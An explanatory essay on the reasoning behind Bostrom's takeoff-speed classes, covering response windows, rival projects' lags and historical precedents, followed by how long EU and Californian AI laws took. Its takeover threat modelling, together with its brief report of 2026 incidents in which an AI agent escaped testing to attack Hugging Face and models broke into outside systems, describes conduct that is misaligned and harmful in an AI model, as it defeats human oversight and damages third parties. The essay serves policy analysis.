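# Why slow, moderate and fast AI takeoff were set at decades, months and days

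## Takeoff, its three speeds and what a response consists of

An AI "takeoff" is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence. The best-known account is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He classified takeoffs as slow, moderate or fast by how long they last, and linked each length to what people and governments could still do in that time. In his account of takeoff, superintelligence means "strong superintelligence", a system vastly more capable than all of present humanity combined, though the term has looser meanings elsewhere.

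### The landmarks of a takeoff

Bostrom explains takeoff with a graph that plots the intellectual capability of the most advanced AI system at each moment. The curve starts low, bends upward and crosses several horizontal lines.

The lowest line is the human baseline, the intellectual capability of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country, such as a library and a web connection. Takeoff begins when the curve reaches this line. The civilization baseline is higher and marks the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, which is higher still, though the system may keep improving after that.

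Bostrom fixes both baselines at their 2014 levels. Otherwise they would rise as people got better tools, including AI, and a machine could improve for years without getting closer to them.

Two lengths of time on the graph are easy to confuse. If *H* is the date on which the curve reaches the human baseline and *S* the date on which it reaches strong superintelligence, then

- time until takeoff = *H* − today
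- takeoff duration = *S* − *H*

Bostrom's three classes concern only how long the takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts, which is a separate question from when human-level AI arrives. Someone could expect human-level AI only in 2150 and superintelligence three days later, or human-level AI next year and then a century of gradual improvement.

| Class | Takeoff duration |
| --- | --- |
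| Slow | Decades or centuries |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days |

Bostrom introduces each interval with "such as", so the intervals are examples more than exact limits. A takeoff of three weeks, for example, falls between "days" and "months". Each class also covers a wide range. Takeoffs of ten minutes and five days are both fast, although the second gives people 720 times as long to act. Bostrom argues that a slow takeoff is improbable.

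The vertical axis has no unit, and Bostrom says that the scheme leaves out complications. One of them affects the dates directly. A system might be far above the human baseline at some kinds of work and below it at others, and then people could reasonably disagree about whether takeoff had begun. (Other authors avoid the problem by defining takeoff through economic growth.)

The last landmark is a point on the curve. At the crossover, the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement, and the work of people becomes the lesser source. The reason this matters for speed is visible in a simple formula of Bostrom's:

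$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Human engineers supply most of the optimization power before the crossover, and the system itself supplies most of it afterwards. Each gain in capability then adds to the effort behind the next, so growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises fast enough to cancel the effect. Bostrom calls the formula merely qualitative, since putting numbers in it would require agreed measures of intelligence, effort and difficulty.

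*Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, gives a numerical example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working time searching the web, so the improvement saves them 0.05% of their working time and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is so small that the company would need almost 1,400 such rounds to double its pace. Now suppose that Google's employees relied on its products for so much of their lives that one round of improvements made them 10% more productive. The pace would then double after seven or eight rounds. The post places the crossover in this second situation, which its author finds hard to imagine even for Google.

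The same post compares two model projects that begin at a tenth of the size of the rest of the world and grow equally fast at first. One supplies all its own inputs. The other gets most of its help from outside and takes far longer to reach the crossover, because it must first grow as large as the world that was helping it. Bostrom says only that the crossover happens somewhere during takeoff, if it happens at all. A takeoff could therefore spend most of its calendar time before the crossover and finish quickly afterward, and people could keep doing most of the work for much longer in one takeoff than in another of equal duration.

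### Hard and soft takeoff

Before Bostrom's book, people mostly spoke of two takeoff speeds, "hard" and "soft". Guesses about the length of the transition are older than these terms. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence within thirty years and that the change might come "in the blink of an eye". He used "singularity" to mean the point beyond which the old ways of predicting human affairs fail. He mentioned a story in which the major changes take hours, and wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards.

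Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, tried to be more specific by splitting the process into phases. In the first, which he thought would take a few hours at most, an entity slightly more inventive than any human rewrites its own software until it makes the best possible use of every computer it can reach, probably the whole internet. In the second, it gains control of companies and has them build machine tools and more computers. He thought a human-level mind would need between a few days and three weeks for this phase, and that the entity might manage it in hours. Clemmensen offered no measurements to support these figures. He imagined the tasks one after another and estimated how long each would take.

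The earliest dated use of "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" as a pair that is easy to trace is a message of 16 September 1998 to the Extropians, an email list for enthusiasts of radical technological change, though older uses may well exist. In that message, *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) listed three possibilities: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff, or a soft takeoff. He attached no lengths of time to the terms, but he bet that a "very hard takeoff" was the most likely outcome. He wrote that the list was "for planning purposes", so he had a practical use for the distinction in mind from the start. The economist Robin Hanson, who had forwarded the message, replied about half an hour later. His reply, included in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions about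 how fast the changes would come but would not elaborate on or defend them.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length proposal for building benevolent AI, defines a hard takeoff in its glossary as a transition to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". Unlike in Bostrom's definition, a hard takeoff could begin from a mind still below the human level. The glossary has no entry for "soft takeoff", but it has one for "controlled ascent", a feature that programmers would have to build in beforehand to make a young AI save its state and stop if its self-improvement suddenly accelerated.

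Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, said that a soft takeoff takes years and that people might dispute when it began and ended. A hard takeoff, he said, takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" (a little over four days) and comes without obvious precursors. He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake and thought it might well be impossible to plan for rationally. He therefore recommended working towards a soft takeoff, especially through tools that amplify human intelligence, so that researchers might keep up with events and retain some control over them.

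In *Should we fear AI and singularity?*, an undated interview with the consultancy Roland Berger, however, Vinge said that a hard takeoff might take just a few months, or a few hours, and would be "too fast for any human planning". A soft one might last years or decades. His upper limit for a hard takeoff is a few months here rather than about four days, but he makes the remark about planning in both places. Two informal statements by one author are limited evidence, but they suggest that Vinge saw the inability to plan as the fixed part of the idea and the number of hours as an illustration.

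In March 2008 the blog post *Better word than "singularity"* proposed renaming the whole event "the takeoff", partly because students of the subject already spoke regularly of hard and soft takeoffs. Bostrom's three classes did not replace those terms. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, cited Bostrom's book but still used two speeds. A hard takeoff would take minutes, hours or days and a soft one perhaps many months or years, with no precise boundary between them. In his view, the distinction matters in practice because a soft takeoff may leave people a chance to intervene if the first systems have design flaws.

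Sarma's hard takeoff is as long as Bostrom's fast one, but his soft takeoff matches Bostrom's moderate one. Vinge's "years or decades" covers both moderate and slow. Reading "soft" as "slow" will therefore often put the length of a takeoff off by a factor of ten or more.

Sarma also distinguished takeoff speed, the rate at which the machines' intelligence changes, from the rate at which the world around them changes. He used this distinction to argue that a hard takeoff could be less disruptive than a slower one if the systems were well designed, because more intelligent systems would act with more care and skill. That conclusion depends entirely on good design, but the two rates could differ even without it. For example, a system could become much more capable while people outside the laboratory saw little change.

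### Response time and the response window

To ask whether people could respond to a takeoff, it helps to break a response into stages. There are four:

1. Noticing: somebody recognises a warning sign for what it is.
2. Deciding: the people in charge choose a measure.
3. Adopting: the measure gains force, for instance when a parliament passes a law or an official signs an order.
4. Carrying out: people do what the measure requires, until it is in effect.

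The response time is the sum of the four, counted from when the first warning sign appears, even if no one notices it then. The response window starts at the same moment and closes when the measure can no longer change the outcome. A response comes in time only if the response time is no longer than the window.

Suppose the water upstream of a river town passes the danger mark on a gauge at noon, and the flood will reach the houses at six in the evening. The town has a window of six hours. The duty officer needs an hour to see the reading and rule out a broken sensor. The mayor and her advisers take an hour and a half to decide on evacuation. Drafting and issuing the order takes another half hour, and moving everyone out takes five. The whole response takes eight hours, so when the water arrives, the evacuation has been running for three hours and needs two more.

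If people leave at a steady rate, about three-fifths of the town is safe by then, so this response still helps despite being late. Lateness matters more for other measures, such as a flood wall, which may protect nobody if it still has a hole in it at six o'clock.

The town could do better next time in several ways. An automatic alarm might cut the noticing to ten minutes. A rule adopted in advance, under which the order goes out whenever the gauge passes the mark, might cut deciding and adopting to ten minutes together. The evacuation would then finish after five hours and twenty minutes, with forty minutes to spare. Such a rule is an example of standing power, meaning an authority, procedure or device already in place that people can use without a new law or agreement. Standing power shortens the middle stages but not the five hours on the road. The town could also put a second gauge further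 upstream. Three more hours of warning would widen the window to nine hours, which is long enough for the old procedure. Or the mayor could choose a different measure. Sending people to their upper floors might take one hour instead of the five needed for evacuation, and would fit into the original window even with the original delays. Response time therefore depends on the measure, and the same society can respond quickly enough with one measure and far too slowly with another.

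The window for a response and the duration of the takeoff are different quantities. The window can open before takeoff if clear signs appear while the best system is still below the human baseline. It can also close well before strong superintelligence if the system can already evade or block whatever people try. For example, if a takeoff lasts 24 months, the first sign appears in month 6, and the last chance to act passes at the end of month 15, the window is nine months, counted from the end of month 6. If the first sign instead appeared three years before the same takeoff started, the window would be 51 months. Both takeoffs would be moderate in Bostrom's scheme. The hard takeoff Vinge described in 2005 combined a short duration with a lack of precursors, but either can occur without the other. A planner who knows only the duration still has to guess when the first sign will appear and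 when the last chance will pass.

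## The reasons Bostrom gave for each interval

Bostrom describes the three classes in about two pages near the start of the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*. For each class he gives a time interval and sketches what people could do in it, but he never says that this is why he chose the interval. Later readers have often made that connection. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of a 2019 summer programme on AI safety, attributes to him the view that a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe because people would have time to coordinate, and that a fast one would be especially dangerous because nobody could react. Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, likewise took the slow class to be one in which governments and other institutions have time to react.

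Bostrom's pages support only part of this. He clearly thinks longer takeoffs give people more opportunity to respond, but he does not call them safe in those pages, and he has other reasons for caring about how long a takeoff lasts.

### What people could do in each class

Bostrom writes that a slow takeoff offers "excellent opportunities for human political processes to adapt and respond". People could test one approach and then try another. New experts could train and earn credentials. Groups that felt they were losing out could organise grassroots campaigns. Governments could develop and deploy more secure infrastructure, or mass surveillance of AI researchers, if either seemed necessary. Countries that feared an arms race could try to negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. People would develop nearly all of these responses during the takeoff itself, so Bostrom expects most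 earlier preparations to become obsolete as better solutions emerge.

In a moderate takeoff, people have some chance to respond, but little time to analyse the situation, test different approaches or solve complicated coordination problems. They cannot develop or deploy new systems (Bostrom's examples are political systems, surveillance regimes and computer network security protocols), but they can apply existing ones. For instance, if intelligence agencies already treated an intelligence explosion as a security priority, they would probably be watching the most promising private projects, and the state hosting a project could nationalise it or shut it down when it showed signs of taking off.

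Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff leaves "scant opportunity for humans to deliberate", and that people might notice nothing unusual until they had already lost. In the slowest of the fast takeoffs, people might be able to take some simple actions, which he compares to flicking open the "nuclear suitcase", the case that lets a head of state order a nuclear strike. Any such action would have to be elementary, or planned and programmed in advance. An outsider who believed a project was close to success could also step in before the takeoff began.

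The descriptions therefore differ mainly in how much has to be ready beforehand:

| Class | What must exist before the takeoff | What people can still do during it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | Very little | Invent, test and build the means of response |
| Moderate | Institutions and tools | Decide how to use them |
| Fast | Institutions, tools and a plan for using them | At most, set the plan in motion |

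Power already held when the takeoff begins matters a little in a slow takeoff, matters a great deal in a moderate one, and is almost the only thing that matters in a fast one.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two of Bostrom's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, based practical advice on similar reasoning in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014), published the same year as his book. They pointed out that safety researchers did not yet know what form advanced AI would take, so their current work might turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, researchers would know much more about the systems they had to deal with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Growing public concern might also increase the total amount of work hundreds of times over. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people should push towards slow takeoffs where they can,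 but aim current safety research at fast ones, because little other safety work will get done in those cases.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early to design institutions for new areas of governance, such as the rights of digital beings and property claims beyond Earth. This advice fits Bostrom's moderate takeoff, because new institutions have to be built beforehand if nobody can build them during the takeoff.

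### Whether response times set the boundaries

The best evidence that the intervals depend on how people can respond is Bostrom's own passage, which describes each class of takeoff by what people can do, and this changes from one class to the next. Others have gone further and put the response into the definition. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), which maps the routes by which an AI could escape control, says a hard takeoff is "by definition" too quick for even enhanced humans to keep up. This definition sets no fixed length of time, so if people became quicker, a takeoff of a given length could stop being hard.

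Bostrom distinguishes the classes of takeoff "based on their steepness", meaning how sharply capability climbs from human level to superintelligence. This steepness does not depend on whether anyone is able to respond. The opportunities to respond depend on how long the takeoff lasts.

In this passage, Bostrom also gives no figures for how long a country needs to pass a law, negotiate a treaty or train a generation of experts, or for how long a president needs to make a decision. He doesn't derive either boundary from response times, for example by arguing that a certain measure takes six years and that shorter takeoffs therefore belong in another class.

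The classes also don't match the responses exactly. In the fast class, the simple acts are possible only in the slowest takeoffs, so classifying strictly by response would split that class in two.

The moderate class has a similar problem. In Bostrom's most detailed example, cheap digital minds, such as software copies of human brains, flood the labour market over a period of years. Laid-off workers hold mass protests and press their governments to raise unemployment benefits, guarantee everyone a living wage, or tax employers who use digital workers. These measures would normally require new laws, yet Bostrom places them in a moderate takeoff, where people cannot develop new systems. Both can be true if a parliament counts as an existing system and passing a new tax counts as using it. But then the line between moderate and slow has more to do with whether people can build new kinds of institution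 than with whether they have time to legislate. Bostrom adds that the relief would be brief unless its supporters somehow built it into permanent power structures.

In the same example, he allows that upheaval might hinder a well-organised response or make possible more radical solutions than people would accept in calmer times. How much a government can do in two years therefore depends partly on the effects of the upheaval.

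Bostrom does not name coordination among AI laboratories as a response to any class of takeoff. He mentions complicated coordination problems that a moderate takeoff leaves no time to solve, but does not say who would be coordinating. The actors he names are nations, campaigning groups, laid-off workers, intelligence agencies and outsiders who might intervene. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) credits Bostrom with identifying the importance of collaboration between AI projects, but Bostrom discusses this in the book's final chapters on strategy. A ranking of responses that runs from treaties through agreements between laboratories to immediate reaction adds a level to Bostrom's account. The addition is reasonable, since a few companies might agree faster than many governments, but it is not evidence of why he chose his intervals.

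### Where the intervals leave gaps

One of Bostrom's examples takes weeks, which falls between his fast and moderate classes. He imagines a system that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at machine speed. Within a few weeks, it masters the contents of the Library of Congress and becomes at least "weakly superintelligent". That falls short of strong superintelligence, so the takeoff is not yet complete, but the example shows that he did not think it unlikely that a large part of the change would take weeks.

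The moderate and slow classes overlap, whereas there is a gap between fast and moderate. Bostrom assigns "years" to the moderate class and "decades" to the slow class, but doesn't say which includes a takeoff of twelve or fifteen years.

At the start of chapter 5, Bostrom restates the classes in different words without mentioning the change. A fast takeoff lasts "hours, days, or weeks" and a slow one "many years or decades", with the moderate class somewhere in between. A three-week takeoff, which fit no class in chapter 4, is now fast, and an eight-year takeoff, which was moderate, could well be slow.

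Other authors divide fast from slow differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use only two classes, with months as fast and years as slow. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the international duty to regulate AI, uses a similar division, in which a fast takeoff could take "months—even minutes". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), which discusses the steps from a jump in intelligence to a catastrophe, classes months as slow.

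| Source | Shorter class | Longer class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom, chapter 4 | Minutes, hours or days | Decades or centuries (moderate: months or years) |
| Bostrom, chapter 5 | Hours, days or weeks | Many years or decades (moderate: in between) |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Days, weeks or months | Years or decades |
| *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* | Minutes to months | Years |
| *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* | Minutes to a couple of weeks | Months to years |

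A takeoff of four months is thus fast, moderate or slow depending on the author. This counts against the idea that response times determine the boundaries, because some of these authors have concerns similar to Bostrom's about how people could respond, but draw the boundaries elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt and Ord care about how much safety work people could still do. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* warns that a fast takeoff would leave people very little time to work out how to control the system if they had not already done so.

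Even the slow end can be disputed on these grounds. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) includes the argument that a soft takeoff of ten or twenty years is still "a short time in practical terms", given how many parts of society it would affect. Someone who agrees could accept everything Bostrom says about having time to adapt and still start the slow class at fifty years.

### Whether the news gets out

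Bostrom also compares the classes by how much outsiders would know. During a slow takeoff, there would be plenty of time for news to spread. A moderate takeoff might be known only to a small group while it was under way, as in a covert military research programme. Companies, small academic teams and what he calls "nine hackers in a basement" could also work in secret. Secrecy would hardly matter in a fast takeoff, because word would have little time to get out and nobody could do much about it if it did.

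Secrecy can delay when others notice a takeoff. If a moderate takeoff lasts two years and the people running the project hide it for twenty months, everyone else has four months to respond, as they would in a much shorter takeoff. The state that hosts the project could have more time if its intelligence agencies found out early.

Secrecy is a weak explanation of the boundaries, however, because secrets have no typical lifetime. Bostrom gives two examples in chapter 5. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, although everybody knew that silk existed and only the method of making it was secret. British government cryptographers knew from the early 1970s two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography, a way of sending secret messages without first sharing a key. Academic researchers discovered these ideas independently in 1976 and 1978. This secret lasted for years,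 which fits the moderate class, but neither example gives a reason to expect news to escape after about ten years rather than three or thirty.

Visibility also depends on what a project does with its results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a case in which capabilities rise rapidly inside laboratories while the wider economy hardly changes. Outside observers would see little until the laboratories decided to deploy their systems. Two takeoffs of equal length could therefore differ greatly in how visible they are.

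### Whether rivals take off at the same time

Chapter 5 is about whether one project could get so far ahead that it could dominate the world, which Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage". Here the length of the takeoff matters in another way. Suppose one project reaches the human baseline some time before its nearest rival, and that both takeoffs would last equally long. The two overlap only if

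$$\text{lead} < \text{takeoff duration}$$

A project with a four-month lead finishes a five-day takeoff long before its rival starts, but if takeoff lasts twenty years, the two projects develop side by side for almost the whole time.

To estimate realistic leads, Bostrom looks at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed in the twentieth century. The second country followed the first after about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a human into space, 4 for the intercontinental ballistic missile, and 60 for missiles carrying several warheads that can hit separate targets. These lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. He therefore thinks it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time and highly likely that several would go through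 a slow one together, while either outcome is possible in a moderate takeoff.

Unlike the responses, these figures give cut-offs, at about one month and about five years. A takeoff of less than a month would be shorter than all six lags, so none of the six rivals would have started in time. A takeoff of one year would be longer than three of the lags, and one of more than five years would be longer than all six.

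These numbers also fit the new wording in chapter 5. Weeks are shorter than every lag on the list, so they belong with hours and days, and "many years" is longer than every lag, so it belongs with decades. Bostrom may have written loosely in one of the chapters, but the intervals in chapter 5 suit the question he asks there better than those in chapter 4 would.

The figures are nonetheless a weak basis for exact boundaries, because there are only six, all from the rivalry between two countries. Bostrom also acknowledges in a note that each gap depends on what counts as an equivalent capability. For example, his table dates the first Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, the year after the American one, but the 36-month gap fits only a Soviet test in 1955, which he calls the first "true" fusion bomb. He says that surveillance and globalisation may shorten the lags between future projects, but he still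 expects a lower limit, partly because a rival who sees that another approach works better may need many months to switch to it.

One project can also win decisively when the takeoffs overlap. In an example of Bostrom's, two projects each take nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other. When the leader finishes, its rival is six months into its own takeoff and still three months from the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

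The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any single project could get ahead like this. Brundage quotes his argument that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so there is "no one place to improve it". If Hanson is right, one project's head start matters much less, and the timing of rival takeoffs is a poor reason for dividing takeoffs into classes.

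### Precedents in history

Bostrom argues against concluding from history, as many readers might, that a slow takeoff is the most likely and a fast one absurd. The closest parallels to the arrival of superintelligence are the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took decades to centuries. Nothing comparable has happened in months or days, so the historical base rate for a fast or moderate takeoff is zero.

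Bostrom gives the same interval for the Industrial Revolution as for a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff would therefore run at about the speed of the fastest such transformation people have lived through. During the Industrial Revolution, people had time for many of the things on his list, including new professions, mass campaigns and new political institutions.

Bostrom's model for the fast end of the scale may have been global thermonuclear war. In a note to the chapter, he writes that people had widely recognised it over the preceding half-century as a scenario in which the existing world order would end within minutes or hours. The nuclear suitcase in his description of the fast class comes from the same scenario. Such a war has never happened and involves no growth in anybody's capability, so it is a precedent only for how quickly people can lose everything. But it gave him a familiar picture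 of events that move too fast for deliberation, in which people depend on plans and equipment prepared earlier.

Bostrom gives no such precedent for the moderate class. He compares it to a secret military research programme, but only to explain how it could stay hidden.

### What the growth runs on

The intervals can also be explained by how quickly each cause of growth can change. Software can change very quickly, and Bostrom thinks that after the crossover, a system's capability might double in seconds in some scenarios. Getting more computing power takes longer, though not always much longer, because a project can rent it from a cloud provider. A program that runs on a single PC could grow by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. New chip factories and better chip technology normally take several years, but Bostrom expects this delay to shrink radically once superintelligence transforms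 manufacturing.

Improvements that depend on human bodies or human organisations are slower still. Genetic enhancement takes effect only after children grow up, which Bostrom says counts strongly against a fast or moderate takeoff by that route. He also doubts that better organisations could produce anything faster than a slow takeoff, because organisations run by people are "confined to work on human timescales".

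Together, these remarks link the length of a takeoff to the source of its growth. Takeoffs that run on software could take minutes or days, those that need factories would take years, and those that depend on people would take decades or more. This fits Bostrom's statement that the classes differ in steepness, since the source of the growth also determines how steep the curve is.

Later authors have sorted scenarios similarly. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops and examine the time lag in each. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* separates purely digital routes to a catastrophe, which can be fast, from routes that need new discoveries about the physical world. People or machines have to test such discoveries, and testing is slow however intelligent the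 system is.

But Bostrom set out the classes before he discussed these causes, which he uses to argue about which class is likely. The causes also aren't each tied to a single class. A takeoff that began with software could slow down while the project waited for chips, and one that needed factories could speed up as the machines got better at building them. His numerical example of growth, which assumes an initial doubling time of 18 months, leads to a moderate takeoff even though factories don't limit its speed.

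There are reasons to doubt the fast end in particular. Katja Grace, who wrote *Superintelligence 6*, thinks projects would probably have used up the easy sources of improvement, such as spare hardware and the text of the internet, before reaching human level. A system that can read would already have read most of the internet. She also looked at renewable energy, where government funding jumped around 1980, and found surprisingly little sign of the jump in various measures of technical progress. One field is weak evidence about AI, but it gives some reason to doubt that a rush of money and attention would speed up a takeoff very much. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage also quotes, suggested that growing complexity might one day limit AI as it limits human intelligence, in which case superintelligence of Bostrom's kind might never appear.

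### The best explanation for each boundary

What people can do during a takeoff best explains the line between fast and moderate. In a fast takeoff they can only carry out plans made in advance, while in a moderate one they can assess the situation, make a decision and use existing institutions. None of the other reasons in chapter 4 separates days from months as clearly. Bostrom's argument about likelihood does not need this line, since he concludes only that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* reconstructs the argument in ten steps, the last of which is that the transition will probably take "minutes to years", a range that covers both classes.

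Still, this reason explains why there is a line between fast and moderate takeoff, but not where it lies. In three weeks a government can meet and make decisions, but perhaps not do much about a problem it has only just understood. Bostrom left weeks out of both classes, as one would expect if he was picturing clear cases and had not measured anything. The lags between rivals put the line at about one month, but this figure comes from a single pair of space flights.

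The line between moderate and slow takeoffs is best explained differently, by the pace of past transformations. The Industrial Revolution matches the slow interval exactly, and so does Bostrom's remark that organisations run by people work on human timescales. These are one explanation, because people did the work in every earlier transformation and set its pace. The responses are a poor guide, because Bostrom allows new taxes and wage laws in a moderate takeoff and never says how long the harder tasks take. The lags between rivals would put the line at about five years, earlier than "decades". Bostrom does not say that he took the interval from history, so the historical explanation is an inference. If it is correct, "decades or centuries" records how long people took to adapt in the past, which does not show that they need decades to pass a law, conclude a treaty or train a new profession.

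## How long new laws take

The European Union's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to law in force, and its last main duties will apply more than seven years after the proposal. Even the longer period is well short of the decades in Bostrom's slow class. The British Parliament once passed a law in a single Saturday to keep a steelworks running.

To compare such cases, it helps to date five events: the trigger that made people want a law, the formal proposal, the adoption of the text, its entry into force, and the first enforcement. The text becomes valid law when it enters into force, but legislators often set later dates on which particular duties start to apply, and the authorities may get the power to punish breaches later still.

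### The AI Act, date by date

The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the dates for making the law, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates for applying it.

| Event | Date | Full months since the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU leaders ask for a definition of high-risk AI | October 2020 | (six months before) |
| The Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
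| Member states agree their position | 6 December 2022 | 19 |
| Negotiators for the Council and Parliament reach a deal | 9 December 2023 | 31 |
| The Council gives final approval | 21 May 2024 | 37 |
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| The first bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
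| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products apply | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had rules for high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes such as hiring or policing, or as safety parts of products such as lifts. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other services. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the member states agreed their position, and the negotiators had settled rules for general-purpose models by December 2023. If ChatGPT's release prompted these rules, agreement took 12 months from that date, entry into force 20 and the start of enforcement 44. A bill already under negotiation could therefore be extended to cover a new problem fairly quickly. More than half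 of the 44 months came after the Act was in force, while companies and regulators prepared.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the EU reconsidered these dates because the law, though already passed, could not be carried out on time. Member states were late in naming the authorities that would supervise the rules, and the technical standards companies needed to comply were also late.

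The first enforcement came soon after a series of accidents. In mid-July 2026, an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and its department for AI, the AI Office, sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably the better one, because he represents model providers and saw the process first-hand. The later date falls on the weekend when the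 responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

Most of these requests had little to do with the accidents. More than 30 went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data (Mondaq), and a separate set, sent to developers of advanced models, concerned safety and security. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October, about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the accidents themselves (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 14 October 2026).

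Even then it was unclear whether the Act applied. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The companies could challenge this reading in court. The Act gave officials a power they could use within about three weeks, but after two and a half months they had used it only to ask questions.

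Enforcement of an older EU law, the Digital Services Act, suggests how long penalties may take. The Commission opened a case against Meta under this law, which regulates online platforms, in April 2024 and published preliminary findings on scam advertisements in December 2026, more than two and a half years later. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* notes that Meta may still reply before any final decision. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts more than a dozen cases since supervision began in April 2023, with 20 preliminary findings of a breach but fines for only three companies. In its defence, the Commission says that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines. It had just closed another case against Meta in return for concessions, so an investigation can change a company's conduct without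 a penalty, though seldom quickly.

### The law that amended it

The EU moved the high-risk dates through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament agreed its own on 26 March. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists signature on 8 July, publication on 24 July and entry into force on 27 July.

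The whole process took 250 days, compared with 1,198 for the original Act, though the same institutions followed much the same procedure.

The legislators had a deadline, because the original high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. They intended to adopt the changes before then, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, and finished six days before that date. The task was also smaller, since the new law mostly postponed or simplified duties and left the structure of the Act alone. Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. A law that imposed new burdens on the same companies in the same eight months would be better evidence of what the EU can do in an emergency.

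One part of the Omnibus imposed a new burden. After users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced sexualised images of real women and children around the turn of the year, legislators added a ban on AI systems that make such images without consent or generate child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Greens and the Left welcomed the ban, although they objected to reopening the AI Act at all.

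The EU ban started to apply on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft that day, with comments open until January 2027. Without waiting for the final guidelines, officials used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services.

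### American states, Congress and Westminster

American states have legislated faster than the EU, though their laws require less. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, and protects some employees who report such risks. The governor signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after its introduction. Wiener had introduced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. California therefore took almost 23 months from the introduction of the first bill to the date SB 53 took effect.

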